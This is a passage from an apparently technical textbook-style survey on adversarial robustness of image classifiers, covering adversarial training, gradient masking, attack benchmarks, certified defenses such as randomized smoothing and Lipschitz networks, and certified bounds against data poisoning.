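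Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, explained how this could happen. A network can achieve a low loss on one-step attacks either by becoming robust or by learning a loss that curves sharply near each training image, so that the gradient there points in a harmless direction. In the second case, called gradient masking, the adversarial examples still exist, but the attack used in training no longer finds them. Tramèr and colleagues tested the network that Kurakin and colleagues had trained and measured the following error rates at an ε of 16/256.

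| Attack | Ordinary Inception v3 | Inception v3 after one-step adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| One step, computed on a different network (Inception v4) | 43.8% | 36.3% |
| A random step of ε/2, then a gradient step of ε/2 | 80.0% | 64.8% |
| Two gradient steps | 86.3% | 58.3% |

For the trained network, a random first step worked better than a first step along the gradient at the image, even though that gradient was longer on average than the ordinary network's (0.17 compared with 0.10).

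Tramèr and colleagues proposed training partly on attacks computed in advance against other networks, because training a network can't weaken attacks that don't depend on its weights. In their best version of Inception v3, the worst error from transferred attacks fell from 40.8% to 33.4%, while error on ordinary images rose from 22.0% to 24.2%. The network still failed against an attacker who had its weights and computed the attack in several steps.

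### Projected gradient descent

The other remedy is to train against a better attack. Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent, which works as follows:

1. Start from a random point within ε of the image x.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input at the current point.
3. Move every coordinate by a small step s in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Return any coordinate that has moved more than ε from its original value to the nearest permitted value.
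5. Go back to the second step, for a fixed number of rounds.

Each round computes xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + s·sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y))), where Π projects the result back into the allowed range. The attack increases the loss, but it is called projected gradient descent because this is equivalent to descending the negative of the loss. On CIFAR-10, with ε set to 8 brightness levels, training used seven rounds with a step size s of 2 levels.

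A two-pixel example shows why several small steps can work better than one large one. Suppose that changing the two pixels by a and b raises the loss by a + 0.2b − ab, and that each change may be anywhere from −1 to 1. At the original image the gradient is (1, 0.2), so the fast gradient sign method raises both pixels by 1, and the loss rises by only 0.2. An attacker who instead changes each pixel by 0.25 at a time, recomputing the gradient after each step, also raises both at first. But raising b increases the loss only while a is below 0.2. At (0.25, 0.25) the gradient is (0.75, −0.05), so the attacker starts lowering the second pixel. After six steps in total, the changes are (1, −1) and the loss has risen by 1.8, the maximum possible.

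Small steps can still end on a low peak in the loss when a higher one exists elsewhere. To find out how often this matters, Mądry and colleagues restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The peaks they reached were far apart but had nearly the same loss, with no extreme outliers, in both ordinary and adversarially trained networks. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better, so a network that resisted this attack would resist all attacks of that kind. They acknowledged that there might be isolated higher peaks that can't be found by following gradients.

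The theory behind the outer step also has a gap. By Danskin's theorem, if the loss is smooth, the gradient at the exact worst input can be used to lower the worst-case loss. Networks of rectified linear units are not smooth, and the attack finds only an approximate worst input. The justification was therefore empirical, based on the steady fall in loss on attacked training images.

On MNIST, at an ε of 0.3, the resulting network classified 98.8% of ordinary digits correctly and 89.3% under the strongest attack, which used 100 steps and 20 restarts. Tramèr and colleagues point out that rounding each pixel to black or white makes a network about as robust without any adversarial training, which makes the result less impressive. Accuracy also dropped sharply soon after ε passed the 0.3 used in training. The rounding shortcut wasn't available on CIFAR-10, where the network classified 87.3% of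 ordinary images correctly, compared with 95.2% after ordinary training. Under a twenty-step attack, it classified 45.8% correctly.

### Robust accuracy as an upper limit

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and perturbation size. It depends on the attack as well as the model. The same CIFAR-10 network scored 56.1% under the fast gradient sign method and 50.0% under a seven-step attack. An attack may fail because no adversarial example exists or because it missed one. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the model's accuracy against the best possible attack, and only a proof can give a lower bound.

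Some reported accuracies are impossible. Mądry and colleagues mention that Shaham, Yamada and Negahban reported 70% accuracy at an ε of 0.7, with pixel values from 0 to 1. An attacker who can change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every image into the same grey square, so no classifier can get more than about one digit in ten right.

Defensive distillation trains a network, records the probabilities it gives to every label, and trains a second network of the same size to reproduce them. During training, both networks divide their raw class scores by a constant, called the temperature, before converting them to probabilities. After training, the second network skips the division. The defence cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%, and appeared to work better at higher temperatures.

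Carlini and Wagner found the reason for this in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. With T = 100, the second network learns raw scores about 100 times larger than usual, because training divides them by 100. Without the division, the scores are so far apart that the probabilities are almost exactly 0 or 1. A label that trails another by 5 has a probability of about 0.7%. If it trails by 500, the probability is around 10⁻²¹⁷, which a 32-bit number stores as zero. The gradient also rounds to zero, so an attack that follows it never moves from its starting point.

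Carlini and Wagner had designed attacks that use differences between raw scores, which do not round to zero. These attacks succeeded on every image, and the defence raised the average L2 change they needed on MNIST only from 1.76 to 2.2. The temperature, which had seemed to control the strength of the defence, had no noticeable effect on that distance. The fast gradient sign method kept failing even after they corrected for the large scores, and they could not explain why. They also broke the defence without using its gradients, by creating images that an undefended network misclassified with high confidence and then giving those images to the defended network.

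Their attack is an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defence it faces. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, showed how badly the field needed such attacks. They examined nine defences that ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, had accepted that year, and circumvented seven. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes the three ways in which a defence can spoil the gradient:

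- It can include an operation that has no useful gradient, such as rounding. The attacker computes the gradient as though a smooth operation stood in its place.
- It can alter the input or the network at random, so that the gradient changes from one run to the next. The attacker averages over many runs.
- It can feed the output of one network pass into the next many times over, which makes the gradient vanish or explode. The attacker rewrites the problem so that the gradient doesn't have to pass through the whole loop.

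None of these tricks removes adversarial examples. A defence that uses one may still be somewhat robust, but the standard attacks cannot measure how robust.

### Fixed tests and the scores of 2026

Adaptive attacks take expertise, and researchers have little incentive to break their own defences, so they also use a fixed test called AutoAttack. According to *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), it became popular because it has no settings to tune, checks whether its attacks have converged, and combines four attacks. Two are versions of projected gradient descent that adjust their own step size, each with a different loss. The third looks for the nearest decision boundary, and the fourth, the Square Attack, uses no gradients, so gradient masking does not stop it.

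AutoAttack, which combines several attacks, usually finds more adversarial examples than projected gradient descent alone. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) compares the two on robust ImageNet networks, using 1,000 images and an ε of 4/255. For eleven of these networks, accuracy was 2.3 to 6.0 points lower under AutoAttack than under 100 steps of projected gradient descent. The ranking of the networks can also change. One network was more accurate than another under projected gradient descent (48.4% to 46.0%) but less accurate under AutoAttack (42.4% to 43.1%), although the second gap is small enough that it could be chance.

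RobustBench, a public leaderboard, runs AutoAttack on published defences and records a lower figure whenever someone finds a stronger attack. Its CIFAR-10 test limits perturbations to a max norm of 8/255. On that test, the network of Mądry and colleagues scored 44.04%, close to the 45.8% they had reported. Three other defences, from 2019 and 2020, scored below 0.3%, although they classified around 90% of ordinary images correctly.

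As of April 2026, the highest CIFAR-10 accuracy under attack that had held up in testing was 73.71%, from a network that Bartoldson and colleagues published in 2024 in a study of how robustness scales. The network classified 93.68% of ordinary images correctly, so an attacker could still reverse about one in five of its correct answers by changing pixels by at most eight brightness steps.

Another entry shows why a fixed test is not enough. MeanSparse is added to a finished network to suppress small variations of its internal values around their average. It raised the AutoAttack score of Bartoldson and colleagues' network to 75.28%, which would be a record. An adaptive attack, which replaced the suppressing operation with a smooth one when computing gradients, lowered the score to 73.10%, below the network's score without MeanSparse. Adding MeanSparse to a second network raised its score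 from 71.07% to 72.08% under AutoAttack, but the adaptive attack lowered it to 68.94%. A defence built on differential equations lost more, falling from 71.28% under AutoAttack to 64.20% under an adaptive attack.

This casts doubt on a leading ImageNet figure, the 62.12% robust accuracy at 4/255 that *VanillaBench* (2026) gives for Swin-L with MeanSparse added. The same network scores 78.80% on ordinary images. The robust figure comes from AutoAttack alone, and a drop like those on CIFAR-10 would put it near 60%.

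Robust networks are also less accurate on ordinary images, by an amount that depends on which networks are compared. The best robust CIFAR-10 network is only about one point less accurate than the standard network on RobustBench, which gets 94.78%. However, the robust network is much larger and was trained on 300 million images from a generative model in addition to CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. Among listed networks with the standard network's architecture and at least 67% robust accuracy, the highest ordinary accuracy is 92.44%, an error rate of 7.6% compared with the standard network's 5.2%. *VanillaBench* also compares networks with matching architectures and finds a substantial loss of accuracy.

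### Whether larger and more accurate models are more robust

Accuracy on ordinary images is almost useless as a measure of robustness. The standard CIFAR-10 network is 94.78% accurate on ordinary images and 0.0% accurate under attack, while a small network trained for provable robustness is 44.73% accurate on ordinary images and 32.64% accurate under attack.

Larger networks are more robust, but mainly when they are adversarially trained. Kurakin and colleagues varied the number of filters in Inception v3 from half to twice the usual number. They measured robustness as accuracy on attacked images divided by accuracy on clean ones. Among networks with ordinary training, this ratio was highest at an intermediate size, even though the largest networks were the most accurate. Among adversarially trained networks, the ratio rose with size under one-step attacks and mostly rose under iterative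 ones.

Mądry and colleagues explain geometrically why adversarial training needs larger networks. A simple boundary may separate two sets of points, but a boundary that separates the boxes of radius ε around those points has to bend in more places. Their smallest MNIST networks could learn the digits by ordinary training, but when trained against projected gradient descent, they assigned every image to the same class.

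RobustBench lists two families of networks from 2021 that show how the benefit of size tapers off. Networks in the same family trained on the same number of synthetic images. In a name such as WideResNet-28-10, the first number is the depth in layers and the second is the width.

| Network | Robust accuracy, 1 million synthetic images | Robust accuracy, 100 million synthetic images |
|---|---|---|
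| PreActResNet-18 | 56.66% | 58.50% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 60.73% | 63.38% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 64.20% | 66.10% |
| WideResNet-106-16 | 64.58% | not listed |

Increasing the network's depth from 70 layers to 106 added less than half a point. Bartoldson and colleagues reported a similarly modest gain in 2024. With 300 million synthetic images, doubling the width and adding twelve layers raised the score from 71.59% to 73.71%.

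On ImageNet, architecture and training recipe can matter as much as model size. In the 2026 comparison, three networks of one design, with 26, 46 and 104 million parameters, scored 43.1%, 47.0% and 49.6% under AutoAttack. A network of another design scored 50.1% with 29 million parameters.

The computation required limits the scale of adversarial training. With seven attack steps, each update takes eight gradient computations, compared with one in ordinary training. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) identifies this as the main obstacle to larger experiments, though it finds the gains from more data and larger models promising. The gains so far are also narrow, since nearly every score above is for max-norm changes of the size used in training.

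## Proven guarantees against perturbed inputs

Robust accuracy only counts the inputs on which the attacks tried so far have failed, so a better attack can always lower it. A certificate for a prediction is a proof that no attack within the stated limit can succeed. For a classifier f, an input x and a perturbation size ε in some norm, it establishes that

f(x + δ) = f(x) for every change δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

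Proving a guarantee for a linear classifier takes only arithmetic. The fast gradient sign method is the most damaging max-norm attack on a linear model, and it gets the example email past the three-word spam filter only when ε exceeds 0.375, so no max-norm attack with a smaller ε can succeed.

A certificate shows that an answer is stable, but the answer may still be wrong. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly and with a certificate at ε. The model's accuracy against the best possible attack lies between its certified accuracy and its measured robust accuracy. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, stress that robustness and certifiability are independent. A network may resist every attack even if there is no way to prove it. Linear classifiers can always be certified, though the certified radius may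 be tiny.

For networks of rectified linear units, checking exactly whether an adversarial example exists is NP-complete, so every known exact method can take exponentially long in the worst case. Early exact tools needed up to several hours for one input to a network with a few hundred hidden units. Faster methods compute an upper bound on what the attacker can achieve. If that bound is too low to change the label, the input is certified as safe. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, because the bound may be loose.

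### Bounding the gradient over the whole permitted range

Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, found such a bound for networks with one hidden layer. Let F(x) be the score of a wrong label minus the score of the correct one, so that the attacker wins when F rises above zero. The fast gradient sign method relies on the estimate F(x) + ε‖∇F(x)‖₁, which can be far too low if the gradient changes close to x, as it does under gradient masking. Raghunathan and colleagues replaced the gradient at x with the largest gradient anywhere in the permitted range:

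F(x + δ) ≤ F(x) + ε · max ‖∇F(x̃)‖₁, over all x̃ within ε of x in max norm.

This inequality holds without approximation, because the total change in F comes from adding up the slopes along the line from x to x + δ, none of which exceeds the maximum. The remaining work is to bound that maximum.

1. The network computes F(x) = v·σ(Wx), where W holds the first-layer weights, σ is the rectified linear unit and v is the difference between the second-layer weights of the two labels. Its gradient is Wᵀdiag(v)s, where s lists the slope of each hidden unit, which is 0 or 1.
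2. Allow s to be any list of numbers between 0 and 1, including combinations that no input produces. This can only raise the maximum, and it removes x from the problem.
3. The L1 norm of a vector is the largest value of its product with a list t whose entries lie between −1 and 1. The task is now to choose s and t so that tᵀWᵀdiag(v)s is as large as possible. This resembles MAXCUT, a famous problem with no known efficient exact solution.
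4. Rescale s to run from −1 to 1, put the number 1, t and s into a single list y, and collect all products of its entries in the matrix P = yyᵀ. The objective is linear in P. Then drop the requirement that P come from a single list, and require only that it have no negative eigenvalues and no diagonal entry above 1.

The last step gives a semidefinite program, a convex problem that standard software can solve. The relaxed problem allows every choice the original did, plus others, so its maximum is an upper bound on the original maximum. This bound depends only on the weights, so solving the program once for each pair of labels covers every input.

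The relaxation can fail to certify an input that is safe. Suppose a small network has hidden units ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and ReLU(x₁ − x₂), and F is their sum minus 1. At the input (0, 0), F is −1. The attacker can raise it by at most 2ε, so the label is safe for any ε below 0.5. The semidefinite program bounds the rise by (1 + √2)ε, or about 2.41ε, so it certifies the label only for ε up to about 0.41.

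### Training a network to have a good certificate

For networks trained in other ways, this bound was too loose to be useful. Raghunathan and colleagues therefore added it to the training loss. Done directly, this would require solving a semidefinite program at every step. They avoided it with duality, which turns the maximum over P into a minimum over a new list of numbers c:

max over P of ⟨M, P⟩ = min over c of [ D·λ⁺(M − diag(c)) + Σ max(cᵢ, 0) ].

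Here M is a matrix built from the weights, ⟨M, P⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries, D is the number of rows in M, and λ⁺ is the largest eigenvalue, or zero if all are negative. Training already minimises over the weights, so it can minimise over c at the same time, and most of the computation in each step goes into finding top eigenvectors. Every choice of c, even a poor one, gives a valid upper bound, so the network has a certificate throughout training without anyone solving the program to the end.

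Adversarial training minimises only a lower bound on the worst-case loss, which allows gradient masking. When training minimises an upper bound instead, the optimiser tends to avoid weights where the bound is loose, because the bound overstates their worst-case loss.

On MNIST at ε = 0.1, the resulting network of 500 hidden units misclassified 4.2% of ordinary digits, and its certificate proved that no attack could push the error above 35%. Projected gradient descent, the main attack used in testing, raised the error to about 15%. A network of the same shape after adversarial training had only 11% error under that attack, but its certificate was far looser.

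### The linear-programming bound

*Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* (Wong and Kolter, 2017), developed at the same time, gives a bound that applies to deeper networks. The method first computes a lower and an upper limit on the input to each hidden unit over all permitted changes to the network's input. If both limits have the same sign, the unit is linear within that range and needs no approximation. If the limits straddle zero, the method replaces the unit's bent response with the triangle that encloses it, whose upper edge joins the response's two ends. All the constraints are then linear, so solving a linear program gives the attacker's best result in the relaxed network.

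In the two-unit example, each unit's input ranges from −2ε to 2ε. At the point (ε, 0), each triangle allows an output of 1.5ε, although the true output is ε. The linear program therefore permits a total rise of 3ε and certifies the label only up to ε = 0.33.

Solving a linear program for every image and every wrong label would be too slow. Any permitted solution of the dual problem gives a valid bound, and Wong and Kolter showed that one backward pass through a slightly modified copy of the network produces one. They trained a convolutional network on this bound, again at ε = 0.1 on MNIST. It misclassified 1.80% of ordinary digits and 4.11% under projected gradient descent, compared with 81.68% under the same attack for a network trained ordinarily. The certificate guaranteed an error of at most 5.82% under any attack within this ε.

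The drop from 35% to 5.82% comes mostly from the deeper convolutional network. When Raghunathan and colleagues compared the two methods on the same two-layer architecture, the network trained with the linear program had a certified error of 26% and an error of 22% under the attack. It therefore had a better guarantee than their own network but did worse under the attack.

The most computationally demanding part of Wong and Kolter's method is finding the limits for each unit, which requires passing one vector through the network for every input dimension, and more for every unit whose limits straddle zero. Training on MNIST took about five hours on one graphics processor and required between 100 and 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary training. They judged the method infeasible for ImageNet as it stood.

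### Certificates for networks trained without them

A user may want a guarantee for a network that someone else has already trained. In *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) gave a second semidefinite program that handles any number of layers. It starts from the fact that z = max(x, 0) is equivalent to the conditions

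z ≥ 0, z ≥ x and z(z − x) = 0.

The last condition forces z to equal either x or 0, and the other two make it the larger of the two. These conditions involve only the unknowns and their products, so the same change to a matrix of products makes the problem convex. The matrix links all the units. The linear program gives each unit its own separate triangle, so it allows two units to reach extreme values that no single input could produce together. For random weights with m hidden units and d inputs, the linear-programming bound grows as md and the semidefinite bound as m√d + d√m.

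The test used 1,000 MNIST digits at ε = 0.1. In the table, the second column gives the error that projected gradient descent caused, and the others give the share of digits that each method failed to certify.

| Network trained with | Error under attack | Second semidefinite program | Linear program | First semidefinite program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First semidefinite program | 15% | 20% | 97% | 35% |
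| Linear program | 18% | 20% | 22% | 93% |
| Adversarial training, four layers | 9% | 18% | 100% | does not apply |

For the network from their first paper, the guaranteed error fell from 35% to 20% without any change to the network, so most of the original gap between 15% and 35% came from a loose bound, not from undiscovered attacks. The linear program gave no useful certificate for the adversarially trained network, but the new method proved that its error was at most 18%. Some of its uncertified digits may be truly vulnerable, since the attack left them much closer to being misclassified than the certified digits, with an average margin of 1.2 compared with 4.5.

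The method requires a separate semidefinite calculation for each input, which took about 25 minutes on a four-core processor. The bound is also weaker for deeper networks. In *On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples*, Zhang (2020) studied a least-squares version of the attack problem and proved that the certificate is exact for networks with one hidden layer, under mild assumptions. Zhang also explained why it is usually conservative for networks with several hidden layers.

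### Randomized smoothing

In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) built a new classifier, g, from any classifier f, without analysing the network. To classify x, g makes many copies of it, adds independent normal noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate of each copy, runs f on them, and returns the most common label.

Suppose f labels a noisy copy of x as A with probability p, where p is above one half. An attacker who moves x by δ also moves the cloud of noisy copies by δ. For the attack to work, A must lose its majority in the shifted cloud. The proof must hold for any f, so it must cover the worst f that still outputs A with probability p around x.

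That worst f has a share 1 − p of the original cloud to label as something else, and it does the most damage by spending this share where the shift increases the probability most. For normal noise, the relative increase depends only on how far a point lies in the direction of δ. The worst f is therefore a linear classifier with its boundary at right angles to δ. To leave probability p on the near side, the boundary must lie at a distance σΦ⁻¹(p) from x, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. After the shift, the probability of A is

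Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ),

which exceeds one half exactly when ‖δ‖₂ < σΦ⁻¹(p). That is the certified radius.

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1.28 and the radius is about 0.64 in L2 norm. An attack of length 0.5 could lower the probability of A to 61%, which is still a majority. If p were 0.99, the radius would be 1.16. Cohen and colleagues also proved that no larger radius can be guaranteed from p alone, because the linear classifier in the proof would fail just beyond it.

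Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so the procedure estimates it. The main experiments used 100 noisy copies to guess the label and another 100,000 to find a lower limit for p. The resulting certificate has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong. Sampling also limits the radius to slightly less than 4σ, even if all 100,000 copies receive the same label.

Smoothing made certificates possible on full-size ImageNet photographs, where earlier methods had failed. Cohen and colleagues reported these figures from 500 test images:

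| L2 radius | Noise level σ | Certified accuracy | Accuracy without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 37% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 12% | 44% |

A change of length 1.0 is small for a photograph. It could alter 100 pixel values by 25 brightness steps each, or 1,000 by 8. Certifying larger changes requires more noise, which destroys detail the classifier needs.

Certifying one ImageNet image took 110 seconds. A prediction without a certified radius needed 100 copies and 0.15 seconds, but the classifier gave no answer 12% of the time because the vote was too close. An attacker can also prevent an answer with changes slightly smaller than the certified radius. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports reducing the computation needed for certification nearly tenfold by replacing much of the sampling with an analytic approximation.

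### Why smoothing is weak in the max norm

A change of ε to each of d coordinates has an L2 norm of ε√d, so an L2 radius of R guarantees a max-norm radius of only R/√d. For a colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, √d is about 388, so an L2 radius of 1 covers changes of up to 0.0026 per value, less than one brightness step. Certifying the common ImageNet limit of four steps would take an L2 radius of about 6.1. Even with unanimous votes from 100,000 copies, σ would have to be about 1.6, which is more than the whole range from black to white.

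Other kinds of noise do not remove the problem. *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) proved that any noise which protects every possible base classifier in max norm needs a standard deviation that grows at least in proportion to √d for nearly all pixels. The paper concluded that the noise eventually obscures the image.

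Cohen and colleagues pointed out that larger images can tolerate more noise. If an enlarged photograph has four pixels for every original one, averaging them halves the noise, so the noise level σ can double. But √d also doubles, so the max-norm radius does not improve. The similar negative result in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) applies only to methods that use nothing but the probability of the correct label under noise, so it does not rule out certificates that use more information about the base classifier.

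### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

In October 2026, *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* named smoothing and Lipschitz networks as the best current methods for the L2 norm. A Lipschitz network builds on the layer-by-layer bound that Szegedy and colleagues computed for AlexNet. The designer restricts every layer so that it cannot increase the distance between any two inputs, which means the whole network cannot either. Changing an input by a distance r can then reduce the lead of the top score over the next by at most √2·r, so a lead of M certifies a radius of M/√2. Certification takes a single run of the network and involves no chance of error.

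These restrictions long kept Lipschitz networks small and inaccurate. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) scaled them to two billion parameters. They used weight matrices that preserve the length of every vector, with an efficient way to maintain this property during training. Their best results exceed those of every earlier Lipschitz network they list for the same dataset and radius.

| Dataset | Parameters | L2 radius | Certified accuracy | Accuracy without attack |
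|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, with synthetic training images | 512 million | 0.14 | 81.7% | 92.7% |
| same network | 512 million | 0.28 | 68.6% | 92.7% |
| same network | 512 million | 0.42 | 55.8% | 92.7% |
| ImageNet | 2 billion | 0.14 | 41.2% | 57.0% |
| ImageNet, trained for a larger radius | 2 billion | 1 | 22.4% | 41.0% |

This result is well below the 37% accuracy that Cohen and colleagues certified on ImageNet at radius 1 in 2019 using smoothing. However, smoothing takes 100,000 runs per image, and its guarantee is only probabilistic. On the easier MNIST digits, *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) lists certified accuracies of up to 96.9% at an L2 radius of 0.75. In max norm, that radius guarantees robustness only to changes of up to 0.027 per pixel, roughly a quarter of the ε that Raghunathan and colleagues certified.

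The certified figures for CIFAR-10 are also hard to compare with the 73.71% robust accuracy of the best adversarially trained network. That accuracy is for changes of up to eight brightness steps per value, which can have an L2 norm of 1.74, about four times the largest CIFAR-10 radius in the table.

Hu and colleagues found that certified accuracy kept rising as they widened the network, so larger models may narrow the gap. However, the method is hard to apply to transformers, the architecture behind current language models, because their standard attention layer can amplify a change in its input without limit. According to Brau and colleagues, nobody appears to have certified a transformer at radii comparable to those certified for convolutional networks.

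### Changes outside the norm

Each of these certificates covers only changes up to a stated size in a stated norm. Wong and Kolter mention manufactured glasses that fooled face recognition and small rotations and shifts that fooled image classifiers, all of which are large changes in max norm. The certificate for the three-word spam filter holds for changes of up to 0.375 in each word count, so it does not cover adding even one word, and a spammer can add "meeting" as often as he likes.

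The methods can also handle some other limits on how an input may change. The second semidefinite program, for example, works for any set of permitted inputs that linear and quadratic constraints can describe. But Raghunathan and colleagues note that a proof requires a mathematical definition of the permitted changes, and that no good one exists for visible but inconspicuous changes to an image or for rewordings that keep a text's meaning.

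## A certified bound on the harm from poisoned data

Unlike a certificate against perturbed inputs, which concerns one finished model, a certificate against poisoning has to cover every model that training could produce. In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, Steinhardt and colleagues derived such a certificate for classifiers that a defender trains with a convex loss after filtering out anomalous points. The bound covers all attacks on a given filter, but it relies on two approximations. The same calculation also produces a strong attack, which helps show how loose the bound is.

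### The poisoning game

The bound applies to a game with three moves:

1. The defender collects n clean training points, which come from the same distribution as the data the model will meet in use.
2. The attacker sees these points, knows the defender's whole procedure, and adds αn points with any inputs and labels. (The paper writes ε for α.)
3. The defender discards every point that looks anomalous and trains a model on the rest.

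The attacker wants a high test loss, meaning the average loss on new clean data, so the attack is indiscriminate poisoning. The bound still applies to an attacker who cannot choose the labels, but it may overestimate the harm that attacker can do.

The defender needs a filter, because without one a single poisoned point can sometimes change the model as much as the attacker likes. The feasible set F contains every input-label pair that the filter would keep.

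### Sphere and slab filters

Steinhardt and colleagues studied two filters for two-class problems. Both use the class means, the average input of each class. For a point x with label y, let μ_y be the mean of its own class and μ_−y the mean of the other class.

- The sphere filter keeps the point if ‖x − μ_y‖₂ ≤ r_y, so it limits the distance from the class mean in every direction.
- The slab filter keeps the point if |(x − μ_y)·(μ_y − μ_−y)| ≤ s_y. It limits how far the point strays from its class mean along the line between the two means, and ignores all other directions.

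The defender might set the thresholds r_y and s_y so that 30% of the data falls outside them.

The sphere filter alone is weak when inputs have many coordinates. Suppose the class means are 4 apart in a space of 100 dimensions, and each coordinate varies around its mean with a standard deviation of 1. An ordinary point is about 10 from its class mean, because the variation in 100 coordinates adds up. A sphere that keeps such points needs a radius of about 10, so the attacker can move a point labelled positive 10 units from the positive mean toward the negative mean, which puts it 6 units beyond the negative mean. The slab filter removes this point, because clean points rarely stray more than 2 or 3 units from their class mean along the line between the two means.

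Both filters depend on the class means. An oracle filter uses the true means, which no real defender has. Steinhardt and colleagues analysed it because an attack that beats the oracle suggests that realistic filters are vulnerable too. The oracle filter is fixed, meaning that the attacker's points cannot alter it, as is a list of permitted words for a text classifier. A data-dependent filter computes its means from the training data, including the poisoned points, so a defender can build it but an attacker can shift it. *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (2019) considers an intermediate case, in which the defender fits the filter on an initial clean dataset that the attacker knows about but can't corrupt.

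### From the test loss to the minimax loss

Finding the worst attack directly is very hard because testing each candidate set of poisoned points requires training a model. Steinhardt and colleagues therefore took three steps to replace the test loss with a quantity they could compute. Let θ be the weights of a model and θ̂ the weights the defender ends up with. Let C(θ) be the average loss on the n clean points, and let P(θ) be the total loss on the poisoned points that pass the filter, also divided by n.

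- **Test loss to clean training loss (approximation).** The test loss of θ̂ is roughly C(θ̂), provided that the model does not overfit.
- **Adding the poisoned points (exact).** C(θ̂) ≤ C(θ̂) + P(θ̂), because a loss is never negative.
- **Ignoring the clean points that the filter removes (approximation).** The defender trains on the clean points inside F, but the analysis assumes training on all of them. Under that assumption the model minimises C(θ) + P(θ), so the sum is roughly min over θ of [C(θ) + P(θ)].

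The attacker can make this last quantity at most

M = max over poisoned points in F of min over θ of [C(θ) + P(θ)].

M is the minimax loss, the training loss that remains when the attacker picks the worst permitted points and the learner then fits the best model. If both approximations are good, M is an upper bound on the test loss that any attack can cause.

To justify using the training loss, Steinhardt and colleagues cite a theorem on how far training and test loss can differ. If ρ is the largest permitted length of θ and R is the largest length of an input, then with probability 1 − δ the difference is at most

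ρR × (√(4/n) + √(log(1/δ)/(2n)))

for every permitted model at once. This rules out attacks that work by making the model overfit, if ρ is small enough. The guarantee is rather weak at the sizes in the experiments. For δ = 0.01, the factor in brackets is about 0.03 with 13,000 training points and 0.08 with 1,800. No score can exceed ρR, and a model needs scores of about 1 to bring the hinge loss near zero, so ρR is at least about 1 for any model that fits well. The theorem therefore allows a difference of at least 0.03 or 0.08, which is not negligible beside bounds of 0.07 and 0.10. Actual differences are usually much smaller than such worst-case limits.

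Any error from the assumption about removed clean points is in the unsafe direction. The minimum of C(θ) + P(θ) is no larger than its value at θ̂, the model that the defender trains, so M is too low if the filter discards clean points that matter. Steinhardt and colleagues accept the approximation for filters that are not too aggressive, but a threshold that discards 30% of the data is aggressive. In the reviews that NeurIPS (2017) published alongside the paper, one reviewer asked for more reassurance about these approximations, and another warned that readers might misunderstand the word "certificate", which has a strict meaning in complexity theory.

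### Letting the attacker move second

M is still hard to compute, because the attacker has to choose a whole set of points while anticipating how the learner will respond. Reversing the order of the two choices makes the problem easier. If the learner commits to θ first and the attacker then picks the worst points for that θ, the attacker can only do better, so

M ≤ min over θ of max over poisoned points in F of [C(θ) + P(θ)].

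Once θ is fixed, the poisoned points no longer interact. Each adds its own loss to the total, so the attacker's best choice is αn copies of the single feasible point with the highest loss. The right-hand side becomes the minimum over θ of

U(θ) = C(θ) + α × max over (x, y) in F of loss(θ; x, y).

Every θ gives a valid upper bound on M. If the loss is convex, U is also convex in θ, whatever the shape of F, so the defender can find the tightest bound by gradient descent.

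The worst feasible point is easy to find for a linear classifier with the hinge loss. The loss rises as y(θ·x) falls, so the worst point for each label is the one that minimizes y(θ·x) inside the sphere and the slab. Standard software can solve this small convex problem. The worst point overall is the one for the label with the higher loss.

### A case that can be solved by hand

Suppose half of the clean points are at x = 1 with label +1 and half are at x = −1 with label −1. The model has a single weight θ between −2 and 2, and its score is θx. An oracle filter keeps every point within r of its class mean, where r is at least 1.

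Each clean point has a hinge loss of max(0, 1 − θ). The worst feasible point with label +1, for a positive θ, is as far left as the filter permits, at x = 1 − r. Its loss is 1 + (r − 1)θ. The worst point with label −1 is its mirror image and has the same loss. For θ from 0 to 2, therefore,

U(θ) = max(0, 1 − θ) + α(1 + (r − 1)θ).

A negative θ misclassifies every clean point and makes U larger, so it can't give the minimum. As θ rises from 0 to 1, the clean loss falls at a rate of 1, and the poisoned term rises at a rate of α(r − 1). There are two cases:

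- If α(r − 1) is at most 1, the minimum is at θ = 1. The clean loss there is 0 and the bound is αr.
- If α(r − 1) is greater than 1, the minimum is at θ = 0. The clean loss there is 1 and the bound is 1 + α.

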